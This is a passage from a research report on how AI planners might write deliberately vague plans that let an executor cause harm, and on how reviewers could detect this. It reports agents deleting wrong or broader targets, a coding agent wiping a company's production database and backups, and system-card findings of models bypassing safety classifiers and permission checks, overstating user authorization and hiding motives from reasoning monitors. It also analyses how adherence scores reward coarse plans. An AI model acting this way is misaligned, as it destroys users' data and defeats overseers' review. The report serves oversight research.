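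The version with a penalty for contradicting the plan may be the most informative. The results from the simulated shop suggest that a planner without this penalty would lie about which files it intends to delete. If the penalty led the planner to write phrases like "data no longer needed" instead, and the executor still deleted the same records, then training planners to be truthful would be one cause of vague plans.

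## What do today's agents do where a plan is silent?

Suppose a storage plan says to delete "data no longer needed." If the executor deletes only build files, the vague wording does no harm. If it deletes customer records, it may have guessed, because it couldn't tell which data the plan meant and picked a folder that looked old. It may have drifted, starting with the build files and losing track of the plan during a long session. Or the planner may have chosen the word "data" so that the plan would cover the records, and the executor deleted them as intended. The deletion log could look the same in all three cases.

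Vagueness is strategic only when it is deliberate. The available studies measure guessing and drift, so they show how often agents use the leeway a text gives them, but not whether anyone wrote the text vaguely to create that leeway.

### Guessing at an unclear instruction

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called UnderSpecBench from 69 routine jobs involved in running software, such as deleting an old file, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each job on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behavior of a real tool. For each job, they wrote a fully explicit instruction, then swapped phrases to produce 31 other versions, for a total of 2,208 instructions.

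The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and whether the work is on a contained system or a shared one where a mistake spreads. A vaguer instruction may refer to "the old one" when several things are old. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same in every version, so differences in behavior come from the wording.

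A program compares the state of the system before and after each run. It records a wrong target if the agent acted on anything other than the intended object. It records exceeded scope if the operation was broader or more destructive than the job required, even if it reached the right object, as when an agent deletes the right file by emptying its whole folder. One action can count as both. A run is a safe success only if the agent did the intended job without either error.

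Ji and colleagues tested five pairings of a model with a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer. The agents could run individual commands without approval. They overstepped, by hitting a wrong target or exceeding the scope, in 27% to 46% of all runs. The study's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% includes only the runs in which the agent acted. The next table is also limited to those runs, and shows how the results changed from the clearest or safest wording to the vaguest or riskiest.

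| What changed in the instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target became unclear | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent became unclear | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Possible damage increased | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Agents did far more harm when the target of an instruction was unclear than when the intent was. An agent can often work out what to do if only one object fits the instruction, but when several fit, the agents tended to pick a plausible one from the surrounding files and act on it. The storage plan has this more harmful kind of gap, because "remove" is fairly clear but its target, "data", is not.

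Agents behaved almost the same regardless of the possible damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, and they made mistakes equally often on both. In the earlier notation, the executor's probabilities q(r) barely depended on the harm h(r). A reviewer who expects the executor to be more careful when more is at stake will therefore underestimate the harm. However, the contained and shared versions differed only in wording, so an agent that inspected a system described as shared would have found nothing riskier about it.

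The type of system mattered much more. Agents exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control, and in 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. On the other seven types of system, the rate was between 14.4% and 37.6%. Jobs on those seven types usually change a single object, such as a file, while jobs on the two riskier types work through shared controls. For instance, a rule meant to silence one alert can silence every alert that matches it. The 77.2% figure is rough because Ji and colleagues list seven jobs of that type in one place and mention only three in another.

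Agents could also stop and ask the user. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness, but in only 10.5% of runs in another harness, OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it.

The extra questions didn't prevent oversteps, though. The model overstepped in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, and it succeeded safely in 15.5% of runs in Codex and 25.3% in OpenCode. It seems to have asked mostly when it would otherwise have stopped or done the job correctly. Anyone who requires agents to ask should therefore check what the agents would have done instead of asking.

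These results probably overstate how often the best current agents would overstep, because two of the three models tested were small and inexpensive. The instructions also came from a user rather than from an approved plan that the agent had written. An agent that wrote the plan may already know which object it meant.

A planner that is vague on purpose needs the executor to make one particular choice, so an executor that guesses is of limited use to it. Selection-driven vagueness can cause harm without such coordination. If a planner wrote "data" out of habit and an executor guessed wrong about what it meant, customers could lose their records without either system having aimed at that.

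### Drifting from a plan

An agent can also depart from a clear plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 trajectories, or step-by-step records of agent runs, in which four models tried to fix bugs in real software. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the fix. The study compared this plan with seven alternatives. One gave the agent no plan, two left out a phase, two added a phase, one changed the order, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

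Their compliance score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

compliance = (share of phases done × share of phases in order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that finds the code and changes it, but skips both kinds of testing, does half of the phases and gets half of them in order. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

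When given no plan at all, the agents fell back on habits from training. Devstral-small, a model specialized in coding, mostly followed the standard workflow anyway. GPT-5 mini often left out the test that reproduces the bug. The two DeepSeek models largely went straight from reading the code to changing it. All four fixed fewer bugs than they did with the standard plan. A reviewer who knows how one model fills a gap can't assume that another will fill it the same way.

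But when an otherwise detailed plan left out only the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less consistently than when they had no plan. Overall, an incomplete plan hurt performance more than having none. Agents may take an omission from a detailed plan as a sign that the step is unnecessary. If so, an executor given a long storage plan that doesn't mention making a copy could be less likely to make one than an executor with no plan.

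An agent's habits can also override a plan's explicit instructions. When the plan told Devstral-small to change the code before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first, which was arguably sensible.

Liu and colleagues suggest that agents drift from a plan partly because it competes with a growing record of files, error messages and earlier reasoning. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, which fits this explanation. But it raised the compliance score for only one model, DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may have helped in some other way. On a harder set of 31 bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average.

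An agent has a lot of latitude even when its compliance score is perfect. The score measures whether the agent did the kinds of work the plan names, in the right order, but not how it did them. For example, "change the code" is a single phase that covers both a careful repair and a change that breaks something else.

### Do agents follow plans they wrote themselves?

People wrote the plans in that study. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote their own plans, and each plan went to a general-purpose executor that ran on the same model. The executor could read the plan, but nothing forced it to follow the steps. The tasks came from four benchmarks covering simulated household chores (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified).

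A program then checked whether the executor had kept the structure of the plan. To pass, the executor needed a matching action for every step the program could score, in the planned order. Any extra actions between the steps didn't affect the result, so an executor could pass even if it deleted customer records between two planned steps.

Oota and colleagues report that 22% to 45% of runs kept the structure on three of the benchmarks. A more accurate range is 12% to 45%, because their per-model results show that Gemma-4 kept it in only 12.1% of bug-fixing runs. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, the per-model figures range from 42.2% to 67.9%, although the study's text gives a higher and narrower range.

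Length had a large effect. This table shows the share of one model's runs that kept the structure on each of the three benchmarks.

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4, websites (Mind2Web) | Qwen3.6, bug fixing | Gemma-4, household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 73.3% | 47.9% | 91.7% |
| 4–5 | 39.2% | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| 6–7 | 31.2% | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| 8–10 | 10.0% | 5.9% | 0% |
| More than 10 | 5.9% | 3.6% | 0% |

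Short plans are easier to complete because there are fewer steps to miss. If an executor completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes an *n*-step plan with probability *p*^*n*. A success rate of 73.3% on three-step plans would imply a *p* of about 0.90, which would give 32% on eleven-step plans. The observed rate for plans longer than ten steps was 5.9%, so something else must matter too. Harder tasks probably have longer plans, and the limit of 24 actions per task leaves less room for mistakes on a long plan.

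The exact percentages depend on what counts as following a plan, which is hard to judge. Two people who assessed the same 100 household runs agreed on 71% of them, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The effect of length is more reliable than any single percentage, since the shortest plans did better than the longest for every model on every benchmark.

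A plan's apparent quality was also a weak predictor of success. In the household tasks, a separate model rated each plan from 0 to 3 after seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan, much as a plan reviewer would. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the general-purpose executor averaged 2.84, yet only 48% of the tasks succeeded. In every condition Oota and colleagues checked, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was at most 0.18.

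### Scoring adherence would reward coarse plans

Developers might reasonably want to reward agents for following their plans, but this would probably encourage less detailed plans. That is an inference, since neither study trained a planner.

Under Oota and colleagues' scoring rule, removing a step from a plan can never turn a pass into a failure, as long as at least one step remains to score. Any run that completes all the steps in order also completes the remaining ones. One of their sample plans has six steps, in which the agent fetches a mug, cleans it and puts it in a coffee machine. If the plan said only "put mug in coffee machine", the agent would pass even if it never cleaned the mug.

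If passing had earned a reward, DeepSeek-V4 would have received it on 73% of its shortest Mind2Web plans and 6% of its longest. Some of the tasks with long plans were probably harder, so a planner couldn't gain that whole difference by shortening its plans. But the rule itself gives plans with fewer steps an advantage.

The compliance score from Liu and colleagues is harder to exploit by omission because it penalizes work that the plan doesn't mention. If a plan lists only two of the four phases and the agent does all four, its fidelity is 0.5 and its score is about 0.79. But the planner could avoid this penalty by using a broader phrase. If the plan had a single phase called "fix the bug" and the scorer accepted all four kinds of work as part of it, the score would be 1. A phrase like "remove data no longer needed" could avoid the penalty in the same way.

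A grader that requires detail, like the one in the co-scientist project, would work against this. Liu and colleagues also advise developers not to maximize compliance, but their reason is that agents sometimes do better work by adapting the plan.

### The PocketOS database

In one well-documented case of overreach, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single command to Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

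A coding agent deleted a company's production database while doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The agent ran into a mismatched login credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help. Ji and colleagues cite the case as one where the user meant the work to stay in staging but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. The disruption lasted 30 hours, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the data had since been restored.

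The agent seems to have guessed how to handle an obstacle that the instruction hadn't covered. It later wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation even if it isn't the real one. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent had worded a plan to keep the deletion possible.

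Weak safeguards also contributed, perhaps more than vague authority did. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. The access token had broad permissions, and Railway let one command wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. If the token had been limited to staging, the same guess would have done much less damage.

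### Overreach in newer models

Newer models appear to overreach less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be done safely. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. When the models were given a policy on when to get the user's approval, the rate fell sharply for Sol, to 8.0%, but only slightly for Astra, to 3.0%.

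OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on its own employees' coding tasks and looked for misaligned behavior. It attributes such behavior in coding mostly to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. An executor that reads a plan this way treats every gap as permission, which makes vague plans more dangerous even if the planner has no hidden aim.

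OpenAI based this diagnosis on the model's written reasoning. It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so this method could miss other motives.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier Claude models. If that holds for plans, a clause such as "but no customer records" should restrain it more reliably. Anthropic's monitoring also found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched subagents with permission checks turned off. In some of the workarounds, it overstated what the user had authorized. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal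 of its own.

Guessing and drift don't explain one finding. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. An agent with that awareness isn't merely unsure what is allowed. But the finding concerns awareness when the model acts. Strategic vagueness would require the planner to have that awareness when writing the plan, and to word the plan differently because of it.

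## How can a reviewer detect vagueness that serves a harmful choice?

Before execution, someone reviewing the storage plan has only its text, "remove data no longer needed", and perhaps the planner's working notes. To catch strategic vagueness, the reviewer has to notice that the wording is open, judge whether that could lead to harm, and find out whether the planner left it open for a purpose. A method that works for one of these tasks may be useless for another. For example, a plan full of vague words can have almost no latitude, meaning that everything it permits is about equally harmful, and an honest planner that hasn't looked at the disks yet can write a plan with enormous latitude.

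### Finding vague wording

The simplest detectors count words. Icard, Claveau and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts*, describe VAGO, a program that checks English and French texts against a list of 1,640 vague terms. Nine of them express approximation ("approximately"), 18 express generality ("some", "at most") and 43 express degree ("big", "old"). The other 1,570 are words such as "good" and "intelligent", which combine several qualities. VAGO's two main scores for a sentence are:

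vagueness = vague terms ÷ all words

detail = names ÷ (names + vague terms)

A sentence's detail score is the number of names divided by the total number of names and vague terms. Names include people, places, institutions, dates and numbers. A sentence about Joseph Bonaparte's career has nine names and one vague term ("important"), so it scores 9/10. A sentence recommending "an excellent herbal decoction" as a quick cure for Covid-19 has one name and two vague terms, so it scores 1/3. A measurement can keep a word from counting as vague, as with "tall" in "180cm tall", an example from *HYBRINFOX at CheckThat! 2024* (2024).

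Icard and colleagues built VAGO to separate opinion from fact, and it rated French satirical articles as vaguer than ordinary news. VAGO would be a poor guide to the storage plan, because most of what that plan leaves open comes from the noun "data", while VAGO's 18 generality terms are words like "some". If VAGO counted "needed" as vague, the plan's detail score would be 0. Adding "on Sunday night" would raise the score to 1/2 without ruling out any deletion. Adding "but no customer records" instead would remove most of the danger but leave the score at 0, because the clause contains no names.

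Language models can judge a text in context instead of checking its words against a list. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well language models recognize ten kinds of covert influence, including "strategic vagueness". Their definition covers weasel words ("some experts believe"), equivocation and excessive hedging, which let a system avoid saying anything that could turn out false. It therefore applies to a system's claims, while this report uses the term for vagueness about what a plan allows its executor to do.

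To get answers with known labels, the researchers set up two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, to be evasive about one topic (AI in one version, exercise in another) and to answer normally otherwise. The models produced about 400 answers, half of them evasive. Larger models then judged each answer using the definition of strategic vagueness, the definitions of all ten categories, or only a general question about manipulation.

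| Judge | What it received | Vague answers missed | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The definition | 23% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten definitions | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | General question | 96% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | The definition | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten definitions | 97% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | General question | Over 99% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | The definition | 12% | 0.5% |
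| Claude Opus 4 | General question | 12% | 29% |

Without the definition, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 missed nearly all the vague answers. Claude Opus 4 found just as many with or without the definition, but without it also flagged more than a quarter of the clean answers. GPT-5.4, the newer OpenAI model, missed more than GPT-4.1 in every condition, so a reviewer can't assume that a more capable model will be better at detecting vagueness.

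One likely reason for the misses is that hedging looks like ordinary caution, which developers encourage. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of another judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often rationalized manipulative answers as harmless. People also found the category difficult. Three annotators labeled 40 of the answers and reached a kappa of 0.59, the second-lowest agreement of the ten categories, although their majority verdict was correct every time.

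### How many flags would be right?

Half of the answers in this test were vague, but deliberate vagueness is probably much rarer in ordinary use. If a share π of texts are vague, and a judge flags a share *t* of the vague ones and a share *f* of the clean ones, then:

share of flags that are right = *t*π ÷ [*t*π + *f*(1 − π)]

If 1% of 10,000 answers were vague, GPT-4.1 with the definition would flag 77 of the 100 vague answers and about 48 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 61% of its flags would be right. Claude Opus 4 with the general question would flag 88 vague answers and about 2,850 clean ones, so only 3% of its flags would be right. A reviewer would have to read more than 30 flagged answers, on average, to find a vague one.

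The estimate that 61% of flags are right is uncertain because GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate of 0.5% comes from a single mistake among about 205 clean answers. A second mistake would have lowered the estimate to 44%. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.7%, so between 22% and 98% of the flags could be right.

All of these numbers are for hedged chat answers, not plans. The storage plan contains no hedging, so a judge looking for phrases like "some experts believe" would find nothing wrong with it. A reviewer could give the judge a definition written for plans. This might help as much as the definition did for chat answers, but nobody seems to have measured it.

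### Finding vagueness that matters

Even a perfect detector of vague wording would flag far too much, since every plan leaves something open. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called SpecGAP that focuses on gaps with consequences. They took detailed requirements documents for 100 software projects, deleted 484 conditions that a user would want to decide, and checked that the remaining text didn't give the answers away. One deleted condition was a rule for scoring unanswered questions in an evaluation, which could reverse the ranking of the models.

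A language model acting as a monitor reads the incomplete document and the finished code. It must list the important behavior that the code determines but the document doesn't specify, and write a question for the user about each point. Its main score combines the share of deleted conditions it finds and the share of its findings that are correct. Partial matches get half credit. A monitor that found half of the conditions and was right in half of its reports would score 0.5.

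Eight models scored between 0.12 and 0.49. Sun and colleagues also tried a program that groups related pieces of code and shows the monitor how they connect, which raised the scores to between 0.22 and 0.56. When the better monitors found a gap, they asked good questions about it, scoring around 0.95 out of 1.

A separate test measured how well three of the models detected projects with a gap worth raising with the user. They flagged 64% to 84% of the projects that had such a gap and 16% to 28% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3, with the code organized for it, had rates of 80% and 16%. If one project in ten had a consequential gap, about 36% of GLM-5.3's flags would be right. Flags with that accuracy are still useful because a false alarm usually leads to only one unnecessary question for the user.

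When the monitors failed, they had usually seen the relevant code. Kimi K3, the highest scorer, did not fully identify 258 of the 484 conditions, and it had seen the code needed to identify them in 196 of those cases. Showing a monitor more material would therefore fix only a minority of its failures. More reasoning might help, since all eight models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low.

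SpecGAP is easier than plan review in one respect, because the finished code shows which choice the software made. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models only text. Each of its 660 descriptions of research methods had one gap that would force a programmer to guess at something essential. Of these gaps, 163 were real ones that someone had run into when trying to reproduce the work. The researchers created the other 497 by altering one detail in a complete description.

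GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 13 models, located 9.6% of the real gaps and 12.2% of the artificial ones when given one attempt per description. It was much better at judging whether a description was complete, so it could often tell that something was missing without being able to say what. When the researchers told it where a real gap was, it produced a useful question or instruction for filling that gap 80.6% of the time. Nobody had tried to hide these gaps, and a planner whose wording had passed many rounds of selection might leave gaps that are harder to locate.

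Models are better at finding a gap if they can list as many as they like. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, inserted one open decision into each of a set of small programming tasks. Models that reviewed the finished work, with its requirement, tests and code, named that decision in only 4 of 30 reviews. Models that reviewed the requirement itself named it in all 30, but they typically listed seven points per review, and only 17% of the points concerned that decision. A reviewer still has to work out which of the seven could hurt someone.

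### Refinement sampling

One way to rank the gaps is to try them out. Refinement sampling uses a model to write many refinements, or fully specified versions, of a plan:

1. Give the model the plan, the rules that bind the executor, the executor's target and a list of what is on the system.
2. Have it write many complete executions, and discard any that contradict the plan or the rules.
3. Run each execution on a copy of the system, or simulate it, and score the harm.
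4. For each open choice, switch between the options while keeping everything else fixed, and record how much the harm changes.
5. Ask the planner about the choices with the widest spread, add its answers to the plan and sample again.

Suppose 100 samples of the storage plan include 70 that delete build files (harm 0), 25 that delete backups (harm 5) and 5 that delete customer records (harm 100). Moving the job from Sunday to Monday doesn't change the harm, while switching from build files to customer records raises it by 100. The reviewer should therefore ask which data the executor will delete and needn't ask about the day.

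The average harm in these samples is 6.25, so the reviewer in the earlier examples, who accepts anything up to 10, would approve the plan. But the average depends on how often the model writes each execution, and a real executor may choose customer records far more often. The spread is a safer guide because a single harmful sample is enough to show that it is wide.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on plans written by an AI planner. The nearest test is in *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (Matei, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which used two Japanese cities' policies for preventing diabetic kidney disease. GPT-5.1 turned each policy into 100 executable versions, and the researchers ran every version on the same simulated patients. They compared five outcomes, including how many people received health guidance and how much money the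 program saved.

The versions disagreed substantially. The researchers took two common versions, found the first point where they treated the same patient differently, and traced the difference back to the wording. One city's policy didn't make clear whether patients had to meet two sets of medical criteria or only one. After a model rewrote the unclear passages using an official guideline, more than 90% of new versions for that city produced the same outcome, compared with 70% for the other city.

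Agreement doesn't prove that the new text means what the city intended. In the first city, the rewrite also changed a cutoff for kidney function, so it altered the policy as well as clarifying it. Matei and colleagues say they test for consistency, not correctness, and can detect only ambiguities that affect the outcomes they track.

Their measure would also need to change before a reviewer could use it to look for harm. They use normalized entropy, which is 0 when every version produces the same outcome and 1 when all the observed outcomes are equally common:

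H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* ÷ log₂ K

Here *p* is the share of versions with a given outcome and K is the number of different outcomes. If 99 executions delete build files and one deletes customer records, H is 0.08, which counts as very high consistency on their scale, even though the latitude is 100. If half of the executions give the log file one name and half give it another, and the name counts as an outcome, H is 1 and the latitude is 0. A plan reviewer needs to know how bad the worst execution is, but entropy measures only how much the outcomes vary.

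*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a partial test of the idea, in which a system translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times. The translations disagreed for 12 requirements, and for none after the system clarified the text. One recurring problem was overlapping ranges, such as "0 to 200" and "200 to 400", which leave unclear which rule applies at exactly 200.

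*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) is the study closest to a worst-case reading. It used language models to predict the worst outcome that an unclear passage in a communication protocol permits, then ran two independently written programs that follow the protocol. The prediction matched what happened in 63% of the 60 cases where the programs behaved differently, but often the programs did something milder. Reviewers should expect this of worst-case predictions, which describe what a text allows rather than what is likely.

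### When the sampler never imagines the harm

Sampling fails if the model that writes the executions fills every gap in the same harmless way. The model then makes the same mistake a hundred times that the graders made when they treated unstated content as stated. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) showed how common such agreement is in programming. One task was to find the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The task's author wanted the largest whole number, but the models consistently returned the largest number of any kind.

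In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, repeated samples settled on a single wrong reading in about 3% of tasks on the easiest of three standard benchmarks and up to 32% on the hardest. Making the task descriptions less complete raised the rate on one benchmark from about 10% to more than 50%. Because the samples agree in these cases, a detector that looks for disagreement classifies the text as clear.

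Richter and Papadakis also give a formula for how many samples are enough. If *k* samples all agree, then with confidence 1 − δ, the chance that the next one differs is at most ε, provided that:

*k* ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − ε)

A reviewer needs 59 samples to be 95% confident of catching a reading that the model produces 5% of the time, and 299 samples for one it produces 1% of the time. If the model never produces the reading, sampling will not catch it.

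One remedy is to use several different models. In a study Mitsui cites, two programs written from the same ambiguous description behaved differently on 28% of inputs when the same model wrote both, and on 57% when different models wrote them. Mitsui's own remedy is to create the disagreement deliberately. A model names each open decision, then writes two programs intended to differ only in that decision, and a computer checks that they behave differently. In tests with two models, this produced a working contrast for 92.5% of the inserted decisions.

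A model can still fail to come up with the decision. For the storage plan, a reviewer could avoid this by starting with a list of every folder on the disk and checking, for each one, whether the plan allows the executor to delete it. Customer records would come up because they are on the disk. This works well for things that can be fully listed, such as files, accounts or machines. It is less helpful when the dangerous choice is a method, such as how to pick 50 customers for a test, because nobody has a complete list of methods.

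Harm scoring can also fail. A scorer that doesn't account for customers' right to their records may give that deletion a harm score of 5, and the spread in scores disappears even though the sampler found the dangerous option. Conversely, if the sampler keeps proposing executions that no real executor would choose, the reviewer will start to ignore the resulting warnings.

### Testing for a purpose

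Sampling can't distinguish an honest gap from a strategic one because it shows only what the text permits. To test for purpose, a reviewer can check whether the plan is vague where an objection is likely and specific elsewhere. The following tests are proposals, since no published experiment seems to have applied them to an AI planner.

A reviewer can compare, across many plans, how often the planner omits objectionable decisions with how often it omits harmless ones that take as many words to state. If the planner omits 40% of the objectionable decisions and 20% of the harmless ones, about 82 decisions of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The comparison should include only decisions that the planner had already made when it wrote the plan, according to its notes or its record of commands. Otherwise, the difference may only show that harmful details are harder to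 foresee.

**Does the wording change with the reviewer?** One test is to give the planner the same task several times and describe the reviewer differently each time. If the planner is vague because it is saving effort or doesn't know the details, it should leave out roughly the same things for everyone. An honest planner might write more about customer records for a reviewer who cares about them, but it is suspicious if a planner becomes less specific about those records for that reviewer.

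A reviewer can ask the planner for the missing details. If it has already listed the folders and can name the ones it expects to delete, ignorance doesn't explain why the plan says only "data". The reviewer should check the answer against what the planner had looked up before writing the plan, because a language model can produce a plausible answer on the spot. It would be especially telling if the planner said it didn't know yet when its notes already contained the list. This test won't catch a planner that has avoided looking, because it can truthfully say it doesn't know.

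A reviewer can check whether executors repeatedly carry out vague plans in harmful ways, but this check needs a baseline because executors often guess wrong. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents that acted on the least clear targets chose a wrong one 75% of the time, even though no planner was trying to cause this. The storage experiment has a fairer baseline, which is how often a fresh session causes the same harm when given the same approved text. If the planner's own session causes that harm much more often, that would suggest the planner knew something and left it out of the plan.

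The next table shows what each test should find under four explanations for a vague plan.

| Test result | Saving effort | Doesn't know yet | Habit from selection | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits mainly objectionable decisions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Becomes vaguer for a reviewer who would object | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Already had the missing detail | Often | No | Often | Usually |
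| Harm is more common in the planner's session | No | No | Sometimes | Usually |

The entries are expectations, and a clever planner could defeat some of them. For instance, it could also leave out a few harmless decisions so that the omissions look random.

### Why one plan rarely proves intent

Suppose 1% of planners are deliberately vague and always write something like "data no longer needed", and 20% of the others write the same thing for innocent reasons. Of 10,000 storage plans, 100 would be deliberately vague and 1,980 innocently vague. A reviewer who accused every planner that used such a phrase would be right less than 5% of the time.

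Checking more plans from the same model can rule out chance as the reason it used a vague phrase, but can't show whether the model used it out of habit or on purpose. A language model that has picked up the phrase as a habit may use it every time, so five vague plans from the same model are little better evidence of deliberate vagueness than one. If innocent planners instead chose their words independently for each plan, a planner that used the phrase in five plans out of five would be deliberately vague with a probability of about 97%.

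The table also shows why a reviewer who looks for intent can miss harmful vagueness. Investigators might read the planner's reasoning to see why it chose the word "data" and search its internal workings for signs of concealment. They would miss selection-driven vagueness, because the wording came from scoring and there is no intent to find. They could also miss a deliberate planner's vagueness if training had discouraged the planner from writing down its motives. Similarly, in the small training run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, an accidental penalty on a model's reasoning led it to stop mentioning many of its shortcuts.

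A reviewer testing for selectivity checks only where a plan's gaps are. If graders objected when plans mentioned customer records but didn't notice when plans left them out, the planner's omissions will cluster around customer records, even if it never intended that. This habit should still fail the test, because approving the plan leaves the same choice open whether or not the omission was deliberate.

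The remedy still depends on the cause of the vagueness. If the vagueness shifts to match each new reviewer's known objections, the developer has to consider what the planner is trying to achieve. If it stays in the same place whoever the reviewer is, the developer should look first at the graders that rewarded it, because a retrained planner will probably pick up the same habit from them. Making these comparisons requires access to many plans, and preferably to the planner itself. A reviewer with a single storage plan and a few minutes can still ask which folders the executor will delete.

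## What can a reviewer require so that vagueness stops paying?

A reviewer can make a vague plan worth less to the planner than a clear one by limiting what an approval covers. This can work whether or not the planner meant to be vague, which the reviewer may never learn. A reviewer who asks for details instead, such as which folders the executor will delete, may just get another vague answer.

### Judging a plan by the worst it permits

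Under a worst-case reading, the reviewer approves a plan only if the most harmful refinement it permits is acceptable. Suppose the reviewer of the storage plan accepts a harm of up to 10. "Remove data no longer needed" fails because it permits a harm of 100, even though the reviewer expects a harm of only 1.45. If the planner adds "but no customer records", the worst permitted harm falls to 5 and the plan passes.

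This gives planners with harmless plans a reason to be specific. When the reviewer judged plans by expected harm, these planners got approval even with vague plans, so Milgrom's unravelling never began.

The rule also helps with planners who don't yet know what they will delete. In the earlier example of 10,000 storage plans, 50 planners who were hiding their intent to delete customer records were hard to distinguish from 5,000 uninformed ones. A limit separates the two groups, because a planner can promise to leave customer records alone without having looked at the disks. Of the uninformed planners, 4,950 can keep that promise and still finish the job. The other 50 uninformed planners will discover that the job requires deleting customer records and will have to ask for permission. The planners who were hiding their intent must either give up deleting customer records or make a promise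 that the deletion log will contradict.

A reviewer should demand limits more readily than details, because an honest planner often doesn't have the details yet but can almost always state a limit.

The objection from the dishwasher example applies here too. Nearly any plan, taken literally, permits something terrible, so a worst-case reading needs explicit bounds. Ji and colleagues take three from a US government standard for access control: the action, the object it affects and the environment it takes place in. For a job like the storage cleanup, how much is affected and whether the action can be undone also matter.

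| What to limit | Example for the storage plan | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only the build folder and backups over a year old | Customer records and recent backups |
| Tools | Only the standard cleanup command | Wiping a whole disk |
| Environment | Only the archive server | Deleting from the live system |
| Amount | At most 500 gigabytes | A mistake that empties every disk |
| Reversibility | Keep a copy of everything for 30 days | Permanent loss during that time |

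### How English planning law handles an unfinished plan

Developers in England often need permission for a large project before anyone has designed the buildings. They can apply for outline planning permission, which approves the development in principle and leaves "reserved matters", such as siting, design and landscaping, for the council to approve later. But if a project is likely to have significant effects on the environment, the council must consider an assessment of those effects before granting permission. Two court cases about a business park in Rochdale established how much a developer can leave open.

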